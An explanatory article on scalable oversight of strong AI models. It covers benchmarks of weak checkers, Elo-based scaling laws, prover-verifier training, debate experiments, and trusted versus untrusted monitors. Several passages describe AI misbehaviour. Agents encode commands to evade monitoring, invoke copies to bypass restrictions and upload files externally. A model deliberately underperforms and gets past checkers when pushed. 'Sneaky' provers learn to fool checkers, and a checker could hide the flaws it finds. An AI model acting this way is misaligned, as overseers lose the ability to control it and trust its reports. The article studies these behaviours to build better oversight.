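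A better checker helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On easy ones, the largest gains came among checkers that already solved about nine in ten of the problems.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as checkers. The gap between them narrowed on very easy problems, on very hard ones and when the proposer was strong. In those cases, a weak checker can replace a strong one mainly because neither helps much. Discarding the answers a checker rejected raised the share of correct ones by about 10 percentage points at most.

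These proposers' errors got harder to spot because the models had become better at mathematics, not because they were trying to fool anyone. A proposer that deliberately chose plausible errors would presumably do more damage.

### Finding errors in frontier mathematics

Checking a proof is a harder test than checking a final answer, because the checker can't just compare its own result with the proposer's. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of them. The experts marked 780 steps as wrong, counting any step that contained a mistake, rested on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

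Pandit and colleagues gave 29 models three tasks: to judge each step, to judge whether a whole solution was correct, and to name the first wrong step. Their main score, balanced F1, combines the share of correct items that the checker accepts (a) with the share of faulty items that it catches (c):

balanced F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

A checker that guesses at random scores 50, and one that accepts everything scores 0.

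| Checker | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weak checkers failed by approving nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B's scores for single steps imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and caught only about 10 percent of the wrong ones. A developer who measured only how often it accepted correct steps would think it was excellent.

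How strong a checker needs to be also depends on what it has to do. When it only had to judge whether a whole solution was correct, gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, came within about 6 points of GPT-5. When it had to name the first wrong step, it was 24 points behind. Part of that gap came from the instructions. When Pandit and colleagues had the models judge every step and took the first one marked wrong, gpt-oss-20B's score rose to 57.8 and GPT-5's to 75.7, which narrowed the gap to about 18 points. A third team that can send a plan back without explanation could therefore be weaker than a critic, which has to show the judge where the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues had already found that models can detect flaws they don't describe.

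Pandit and colleagues also tested whether checking is easier than solving for the same model. Each of the three proposers marked its own solutions, and for nearly all problems, the share of steps it marked correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that checkers may not need to be as strong as the best proposers.

This comparison sets a low bar, however. A model that approves every step agrees with the experts only on the correct steps, so its agreement rate equals its solving rate. To do better, it only has to catch more bad steps than the number of good steps it wrongly flags. The result therefore shows a positive generator–verifier gap, but not that the checking was good. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate exceeded its solving rate while it approved the great majority of steps.

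All three checkers caught the errors of the weakest proposer, Claude Sonnet 4, most easily, as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted. Claude Sonnet 4 caught hardly any of the other two models' errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. Gemini's difficulty with its own errors is a reason to test a proposer with a copy of itself as checker before using the pair.

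### Have newer models closed the gap?

These scores are for 2025 models. Tests from 2026 mostly use other problems, so their results can't be compared exactly with Hard2Verify's, but they point to the same weakness. In *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), a test on proofs in advanced mathematics, the best checker was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a balanced F1 of 65.1. The older gpt-oss-120B accepted over 95 percent of valid proofs but rejected only 32 percent of invalid ones, for a balanced F1 of about 48. The same model had scored 83.7 on whole solutions in Hard2Verify, so a developer can't predict from one test how a checker will do on another kind of work.

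The figure is lower partly because *AdvancedMathBench* also grades the checker's reasons, giving no credit for rejecting a bad proof because of an imaginary error. This cut the average share of invalid proofs caught by 12.3 percentage points compared with scoring the verdicts alone. The stricter score is the relevant one for a critic. If the hospital's critic rejected the migration plan because of a harmless quirk in the date format, the staff would fix the dates and the allergy records would still be lost.

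*LemmaBench* (2026) uses research-level lemmas, which are smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. Human experts found flaws in 17 to 33 percent of the proofs that a model acting as judge had passed. When the judge instead marked each step and rejected the proof if any step failed, it passed fewer flawed proofs but tended to reject others for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant.

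*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) tested 20 frontier models on grading solutions to problems from the US mathematical olympiad. The researchers had planted errors in the solutions to match the marking scheme. The models' grades agreed with experts' grades less closely than experts' grades should agree with each other. A grading method that allocates its effort with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that learns which of several options works best, had a 26.4 percent higher agreement score and 14 percent lower error than an earlier automatic grader.

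A high score on Hard2Verify wouldn't establish that a new model can catch the mistakes of today's proposers, because the solutions in that test came from 2025 models. If Zhou and colleagues are right that errors get subtler as proposers improve, an old set of solutions will make new checkers look better than they are in practice.

### Turning a gap in ability into a chance of success

Zhou and colleagues measured particular pairs of models, as did Pandit and colleagues. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to find a general rule for predicting the chance of successful oversight from the strength of each side. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which is the checker, and an opponent, usually a stronger model, that tries to get past it.

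They describe skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent a rating of E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 percent of the time. One rated 400 points lower wins 9.1 percent of the time, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1 percent of the time. Each model gets separate ratings as overseer and opponent in every game, because catching deception is a different skill from deceiving.

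A model's rating in a game depends on its general ability g. As a measure of g, Engels and colleagues use each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They link the two with a line that has three pieces:

- If g is at or below g₁, the rating is E₁. The model can't really play the game, so small improvements make no difference.
- If g is between g₁ and g₂, the rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁). Each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill.
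- If g is at or above g₂, the rating is E₂. The model already plays as well as the game allows.

They first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. The weakest models broke the rules and stronger ones did steadily better, but once a model had found the winning strategy, further ability didn't help. Some checking tasks, such as comparing the number of records in two databases, also take so little ability that a more capable model would do them no better.

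The slope α matters most for deciding where to put a stronger model. If the overseer's slope is steeper than the opponent's, upgrading both by the same amount favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues fitted slopes for four games:

| Game | Overseer's skill as models improve | Opponent's skill as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia: a group looks for the one player with a hidden role | Rises faster | Rises |
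| Debate: a judge decides between two debaters | Rises | Stays roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code: one side hides a flaw in code | Rises, from a higher start | Rises faster |
| Wargames: an AI tries to escape in a simulated story | Rises faster | Rises slowly, if at all |

In three of the four games, better models favoured the overseer. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, the overseers were ahead, but their opponents were catching up. Stronger models produced a working hidden flaw more often, but their working flaws were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models. This differs from what Zhou and colleagues found for honest mistakes in mathematics, perhaps because the models in this test were not yet good at hiding things on purpose.

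Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability. It was 51.7 percent for Debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games, with Wargames lowest. The Debate figure is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's higher rate does not show that it works better. In addition, the Debate rating measures the judge, with both debaters counted as opponents, so it does not show how strong a critic should be.

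The 400-point figures also go beyond the data, because the models in the experiments ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a gap of at most 274 points. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue and that no model reaches the flat part of its curve. The researchers told the opponents to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might be better at it. Chatbot Arena ratings also depend partly on how much people like a model's answers, whether or not the model is more able.

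### Adding overseers in between

If a gap of 400 points is too wide, a developer could try to cross it in smaller steps. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that succeeds, the stronger model joins the trusted side and oversees the next one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so their formula multiplies the chances together. For slopes of 1, it can be written as

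p(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

where n is the number of steps and Δ the total gap in general ability. A is the overseer's advantage: how many points higher a model's rating is as overseer than as opponent.

For a gap of 400 points, the results are:

| Steps | No advantage: each step | No advantage: whole chain | 400-point advantage: each step | 400-point advantage: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
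| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 31.7% | 3.2% | 82.3% | 55.7% |

If neither role has an advantage, the two skill curves are identical, so the overseer is always the weaker player. An intermediate model halves the gap and raises the chance of success at each step from 9.1 to 24 percent. But both steps now have to succeed, and the chance of that is only 5.8 percent. To break even, each step would need a chance of about 30 percent. Adding more models doesn't help, because each step's chance stays slightly below 50 percent however small the steps get, and the chance that a long series of such steps all succeed is close to zero.

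An advantage of 400 points offsets the final opponent's greater general ability, so the overseer wins 50 percent of the time. Adding an intermediate model splits the contest into two steps. The overseer in each step is 200 points ahead and wins 76 percent of the time, which makes the chance of winning both 57.7 percent. A third step raises the chance of winning each step by only another 6 percentage points, which is too little to offset the risk of failing at an additional step.

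An intermediate model thus helps only if narrowing the gap at each step reduces the risk of failure by more than the extra step adds. For a gap of 400 points and slopes of 1, this requires an advantage of more than about 174 points. Below that, the weak overseer should face the strong model directly, even though the overseer will usually lose. Engels and colleagues also prove that with no advantage, a single step is best whatever the gap. In a game that very strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps for a gap of Δ points approaches Δ × ln(10)/400. This is about 2.3 for a gap of 400 points, so long chains make sense only for much larger gaps.

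The design of the task matters far more than the number of models. To succeed 99 percent of the time across a gap of 400 points, a single overseer would need an advantage of about 1,200 points. The best chain would still need about 1,120. Engels and colleagues recommend much the same in their online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*: choose tasks where overseers start ahead and gain more from extra ability than their opponents do. They add that in their four games, success falls to almost nothing once the gap is around 1,000 points. (Debate levels off at a coin toss.)

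The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues admit that real steps may depend on one another, so errors may add up or cancel out. If all the models in the chain share a blind spot, such as free-text fields, the intermediate ones use compute without adding protection. The formula also assumes that a model that has been successfully overseen can be trusted to oversee the next one. But a model that behaved well because it expected to lose against its overseer might behave differently when it becomes the overseer.

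### Training the proposer to be checkable

Changing how the proposer writes can give a weak checker an advantage. In 2021, Anil and colleagues proposed a training method for this called the prover–verifier game. It resembles an interactive proof, with the proposer as prover and a weaker checker as verifier, except that the checker is a model that learns when to accept the proposer's claims.

Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the idea on language models at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics problems. Each round of training worked as follows:

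1. A small checker learns to predict whether a solution is correct, from examples with known answers.
2. A "helpful" proposer earns a reward for correct solutions that the checker accepts.
3. A "sneaky" proposer earns a reward for wrong solutions that the checker accepts.
4. The checker trains again on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

The sneaky proposer stops the helpful one from winning with style alone. If the checker accepted solutions because of their confident tone, the sneaky proposer would exploit that, and in the next round the checker would learn to ignore tone. Over successive rounds, the helpful proposer solved more problems and the checker became harder to fool. People with little time to read the solutions also became better at judging the helpful proposer's work, although only the small model had served as checker in training. They became worse at judging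 the sneaky proposer's work, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people, which the developer must not deploy.

A proposer trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one that also had to satisfy the weak checker. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. The second proposer gets no reward for a right answer that the checker rejects, so it has little incentive to learn methods that the checker can't follow. But training only for right answers also made the solutions harder for people to check.

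Whether the tax is worthwhile depends on how much better the checking becomes. Suppose a proposer trained only for accuracy gets 90 answers in 100 right, and the checker catches 20 percent of its errors, so eight wrong answers get through. Suppose a checkable version gets 85 right, and the checker catches 60 percent of its errors, so six get through. The developer has given up five right answers to avoid two undetected errors, which might be worthwhile for drug doses but not for crossword clues. If the checker caught only 40 percent of the checkable version's errors, nine would get through, one more than with the proposer trained only for accuracy.

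The method also needs problems with known answers, so that the checker can be told which solutions were wrong. Migration plans have no such answer key, so the developer would have to train on mathematics or code and hope that the model also writes checkable migration plans. Kirchner and colleagues showed that training a model to write solutions a small model can check also makes them easier for people to check, but they tested this on the same kind of problem they trained on.

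A more recent approach leaves the proposer unchanged and rewrites its work afterwards. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, for every stage of checking the Hard2Verify proofs, including the rewriting. The proposer can then train purely for accuracy, with no legibility tax. But rewriting can introduce mistakes. If the rewriter fixes a faulty step without flagging it, the checker will approve a proof the proposer never wrote, and if it garbles a sound step, the checker will reject good work.

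## When does a strong critic help a weaker judge?

A checker working alone accepts many of a strong proposer's mistakes. Researchers test whether a critic helps by using a strong model as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model as judge, on questions with known answers.

Most of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in consultancy often go wrong because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. A one-sided argument can make a judge less accurate than no argument would, so a good experiment also includes a judge who gets no help.

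### Hidden and visible evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges could not read. Two debaters, one arguing for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, could show the judge quotes that a program had checked against the story. Model judges picked the right answer 48 percent of the time without help, 54 percent with consultancy and 76 percent with debate. For human judges, the figures were 60, 78 and 88 percent.

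Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. The judge was right more often when both debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more, but less often when a lone consultant became more persuasive. A developer who makes the proposer more persuasive without adding a critic may therefore get worse verdicts.

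The debaters in these experiments had read the story and the judge hadn't, so they had more information but not necessarily more ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but that was an easy test because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate brought little or no gain over having the judge answer the question directly.

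On these tasks, the effect of debate depended on the judge. The debaters were always Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma-7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than without it, while GPT-3.5 did somewhat better. For Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was too small to be sure of, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate. A judge can apparently be too weak to use the debaters' arguments, or so strong that the arguments don't help it.

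*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, a more recent paper, also found little benefit for weak judges. It used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Judges working alone were right 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after a debate and 57.0 percent after reading two separate arguments. When the two models worked together to settle their disagreement, the figure rose to 62.1 percent. But a judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with the better of the two models would have been right 64.6 percent of the time.

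### A debate that misled the judge

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from experiments in which debaters chose their own positions. They paired GPT-5-mini with the weaker judge GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B, on programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one.

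The worst case involved two proposers that each wrote a program. The judge could accept both programs, one or neither. When GPT-5-nano saw only the programs, it accepted 30 percent of the wrong ones. It accepted 39 percent after two separate consultants had argued for the programs, and 90 percent after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that at least one must be right. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were correct 11 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 62 percent after consultancy.

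Elasky and colleagues later blamed the 90 percent figure on faulty tests and unclear instructions in the programming benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 57 percent of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. The instructions for one task specified a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten. The judge correctly accepted them, but they failed the test, so both acceptances counted as false.

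Faulty tests probably don't explain the whole result. Elasky and Nakasako had already repaired part of the benchmark, and debate beat consultancy in only one of the eight conditions that used ARC-AGI puzzles, which don't depend on the programming tests.

### Five pairs of models

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a larger study with cleaner tasks. They used 976 programming contest problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

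In each pair, one model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. In consultancy, the proposer defended a solution it had chosen itself, so this baseline is harder to beat than Kenton and colleagues' main one.

The main score is macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If the judge correctly accepts *a* answers, correctly rejects *b* and makes *e* errors of either kind, then

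macro-F1 = a / (2a + e) + b / (2b + e)

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70 percent but a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80 percent and a macro-F1 of 0.76.

The table gives each model's success rate when solving the problems itself, and the gain from debate over consultancy in points, where one point is 0.01 macro-F1.

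| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved by proposer | Solved by judge | Gain from debate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
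| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Three pairs gained a lot and two gained nothing measurable. The judge's own success rate doesn't explain the split. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still made good use of the critic, while gpt-oss-20B could solve most of the programming problems and didn't. (The puzzles were harder, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.)

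On the three successful pairs, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The drop was larger as a share of wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 40 percent of the puzzles wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 70 percent of those wrong answers in consultancy and 47 percent in debate. False rejections hardly changed.

When Claude Opus 4.5 judged the puzzles from the answer alone, 21.0 percent of its verdicts were false rejections and 16.0 percent were false acceptances. Seeing the proposer's explanation helped it recognize right answers, and false rejections fell to 2.5 percent. But the explanation also made wrong answers look better, and false acceptances rose to 27.7 percent. When it also saw the critic's reply, false acceptances fell to 18.5 percent and false rejections to 0.8 percent.

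The critics here did not confirm Christiano's worry that a strong critic would find something wrong with every plan, at least when they were free to agree. They missed more flaws than they invented on every pair, and they objected to a right answer in less than 2 percent of the puzzles and in 3 to 11 percent of the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suspect the rate was higher for programming because a critic can easily give a plausible but false account of what a program does, and a judge that doesn't run the program may believe it.

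### What the critic and the judge each have to do

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it.

The first condition held on the three successful pairs. With the critic's help, each judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own. On the other two pairs, the larger gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at classifying answers than its judge was alone, and the Qwen3.5-35B critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge.

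The generator–verifier gap didn't predict which pairs would gain. Every proposer was better at checking answers (76 to 91 percent) than at producing them (60 to 74 percent). But the gap compares a model's checking with its own solving, not with the judge's checking. If the critic and the judge each spot 80 percent of the flaws on their own, the critic may have little to offer, however bad it is at solving the problems.

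To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and note whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program on an input or working out the puzzle's rule from the examples. The table gives the share of correct verdicts that included such a check.

| Judge | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
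| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two unsuccessful judges checked less when they had a critic, seemingly leaving the checking to it. No person reviewed Claude's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

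On one programming problem, the critic's objection helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree of connected points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic objected to the lower limit, the judge tried a three-point case that neither side had worked through, found that the program's tree had the wrong total, and rejected the program.

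gpt-oss-20B failed on a simpler problem. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named exactly that input. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero. It had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

The two conditions come from only five pairs, and each pair met both or neither. No pair combined a superior critic with a judge that didn't check, so the study can't show how much each condition matters. Elasky and colleagues call their account a well-supported hypothesis about these pairs.

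### Rebuttals add little

The critic's first message brought almost all the benefit. On the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases. On the weakest pair, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, with no clear improvement. Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

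In debates used to reach a verdict, leaving out the rebuttals saves about half the tokens on most pairs. A model might still learn something from rebuttals during training, but the experiments didn't test this.

Giving the judge more to read doesn't by itself explain the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant that defended its own solution, the stronger Qwen judge improved by 2.1 points, which could be chance, and the weaker one got 5.6 points worse.

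### Mathematics and rubber-stamping

In June 2026 the same researchers added results for three pairs on competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the stronger Qwen pair and by 6.4 points for the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on code. The weaker Qwen pair again showed no clear gain.

In the gpt-oss result, debate beat consultancy but did no better than showing the judge only the answer. The judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 with the answer alone, so debate only undid the harm from the proposer's one-sided argument. The stronger Qwen judge did benefit, and its score rose from 0.641 with the answer alone to 0.709 with the critic's opening.

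The judge's recall, the share of cases it labeled correctly, was lower when the critic was wrong. For the stronger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. The researchers suspect that the judges largely accepted the critic's view without checking the solution themselves, although they were instructed to check it.

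The questions that a strong critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, which must account for part of the fall. Still, rubber-stamping would explain why the successful judges' scores ended up so close to their critics'. The high rates of checking don't rule it out, because they cover only correct verdicts and because a judge can check superficially and still agree with the critic.

The critic and judge in every pair came from the same model family, so they may also have shared blind spots. Using a critic from another company might not remove them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten model judges shared so many mistakes that they provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The overlap was greater among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies.

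### Is it really debate, and is the score fair?

The critic in these experiments may agree with the proposer, and the instructions describe the exchange as a collaborative review in which both can win. One objection is that the experiments therefore test a more elaborate grader, not adversarial debate. The researchers accept that their format isn't adversarial, and they plan to train models both in a zero-sum version and in one where the two sides can share an interest. In the second version, a proposer and critic that agree would earn nothing if they were right and would both lose if they were wrong.

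The objection matters less to a developer who wants to catch honest mistakes, who has no reason to make the critic argue against a sound plan. It matters more when the proposer has learned to win arguments or the critic gains from getting good plans rejected, because the results give little guidance about those cases.

A second objection is that macro-F1 may favour debate. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, and macro-F1 penalizes a judge that leans toward one verdict, even when it is only guessing. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 50 percent of them at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90 percent at random scores about 0.40.

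The researchers replied with two checks. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, they calculated that random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, so lopsidedness explains about 1 point of the 14-point gain. They also used measures on which all random judges score the same, including balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. On the three successful pairs from May, balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points and ordinary accuracy by 7.6 to 10.9 points. The gain is therefore real, though a developer who cares only about the total number of correct verdicts should expect the smaller figure.

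### Should the stronger model be critic or judge?

In one experiment on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues kept the Qwen3.5-122B proposer and critic but replaced the 35B judge with another copy of the 122B model. They also tried simpler instructions that, unlike the original ones, didn't tell the judge to distrust the proposer or test the program itself. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

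| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original instructions | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler instructions | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original instructions | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler instructions | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The small judge scored about 0.85 with the strong model as its critic, higher than the 0.79 to 0.82 the strong model scored when it judged without a critic. Once the small judge had this critic, replacing it with the strong model did not raise the score further.

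The table also shows that the 14-point gain was partly due to a poor baseline. The original instructions seem to have led the small judge to invent bugs in correct programs. Simpler instructions raised its score without a critic and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points. The larger judge gained 3.3 points from debate with the original instructions and 1.9 with the simpler ones, though the 1.9 is statistically uncertain. But the simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in every format.

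Below some level of ability, a judge gains nothing from a stronger critic, and the developer should improve the judge first. Gemma-7B did not benefit from debates between much stronger models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, GPT-4o-mini was right 64 to 69 percent of the time after debates on graduate-level science questions, while the smaller Gemma-3-4B was right 47 to 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing between the two answers. The level of ability a judge needs depends on the task. On the hardest questions in the same experiment, both judges did worse than guessing.

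These experiments don't settle whether Christiano was right to want a critic stronger than the proposer. Elasky and colleagues always used the same model for both, so a better critic came with a better proposer, whose mistakes may be harder to find.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and judge on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on them. The hospital could have its head of IT assess old migration plans, some of which failed, first alone and then with the critic's objections. If the critic tells good plans from bad no better than she does, a stronger critic is worth trying. If the critic is much better but her verdicts don't improve, she may need time and direct access to the patient records so she can check whether the penicillin allergy is really missing.

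## Should the checker be a weaker trusted model or a stronger untrusted one?

The head of IT can test a critic on old migration plans to learn how many flaws it finds, but she can't learn from this whether it will report the flaws it finds in the next plan. A weaker model may miss that staff typed allergies into a free-text field, while a stronger one may notice but leave it out of its report.

### Finding a flaw and reporting it

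A flaw reaches the judge only if the checker finds and reports it. If the checker finds a fraction d of the flaws and reports a fraction r of those, a fraction d × r of all the flaws reaches the judge.

Suppose a weaker trusted model finds 50 percent of the flaws and reports every one, while a stronger untrusted model finds 90 percent. The stronger model is the better checker if it reports more than about 56 percent of what it finds, because 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly 0.5. A model that isn't trying to hide flaws should easily exceed that rate.

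But test cases measure d much better than r. A model that intended to hide certain flaws could report everything it found in a test, then report 95 percent in real use and leave out the flaw that mattered most. For flaws like that one, r is zero, and a weaker trusted model that catches half of them is far better.

Developers can also address a weak checker's failings by measuring how much it misses, giving it more time or direct access to the patient records, and asking the proposer for a plan that is easier to check. These measures don't help if the checker has already found the flaw but doesn't report it.

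On the other hand, a weak checker is certain to miss flaws, and will miss more as the gap in ability grows, while a strong checker may never deceive anyone. Many flaws in a plan will be honest mistakes, which even a deceptive checker may have no reason to hide. The judge also doesn't have to trust a checker to use its objections. If it names a patient whose penicillin allergy disappears in the new system, the head of IT can look up that patient, so she has to rely on the checker's honesty only when it reports nothing.

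Research on control protocols, which are ways to use AI models safely even if the models are trying to cause harm, generally favours using trusted and untrusted checkers together over using an untrusted checker alone.

### OpenAI's choice

In March 2026, OpenAI was using its most powerful model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, to check 99.9 percent of the traffic from its internal AI coding agents for signs of misbehaviour. The checker had access to all of an agent's inputs and actions, as well as its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

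The checker caught agents encoding commands to get around monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found any agent sabotaging its work or scheming in real use.

When an OpenAI researcher presented the system online, one reader asked why a scheming model would report on itself. The researcher agreed that OpenAI had to watch for and measure collusion, but thought that using the most powerful models made sense on balance. One reason was that the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came mainly from an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to complete it. An agent with that obsession has no obvious reason to protect another agent, and if its task is to find misbehaviour, the obsession may even make it check more thoroughly. The researcher added that OpenAI checked each agent's work several times with different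 models, including older ones, and should keep doing so.

The discussion also raised the concern that a small trusted model might pick up a larger model's faults, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. An older model trained separately would avoid that problem, though it might cost more to run.

Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had compared the checker's findings with what employees had reported, which shows little about how it would do against an agent trying to evade it. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to plan how to evade the checker, and that this planning should be visible to the checker because models seemed unable to control their chains of thought.

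There was evidence for that at the time. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, an OpenAI study found that reasoning models almost always failed when they tried to steer their chain of thought. The argument was weaker six months later, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers pushed Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform without the checkers noticing and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal checkers on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it does unprompted.

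OpenAI kept the arrangement. By September 2026 it was checking all internal work by Astra and similar models, and it had added the same kind of checking wherever Astra uses tools for outside customers.

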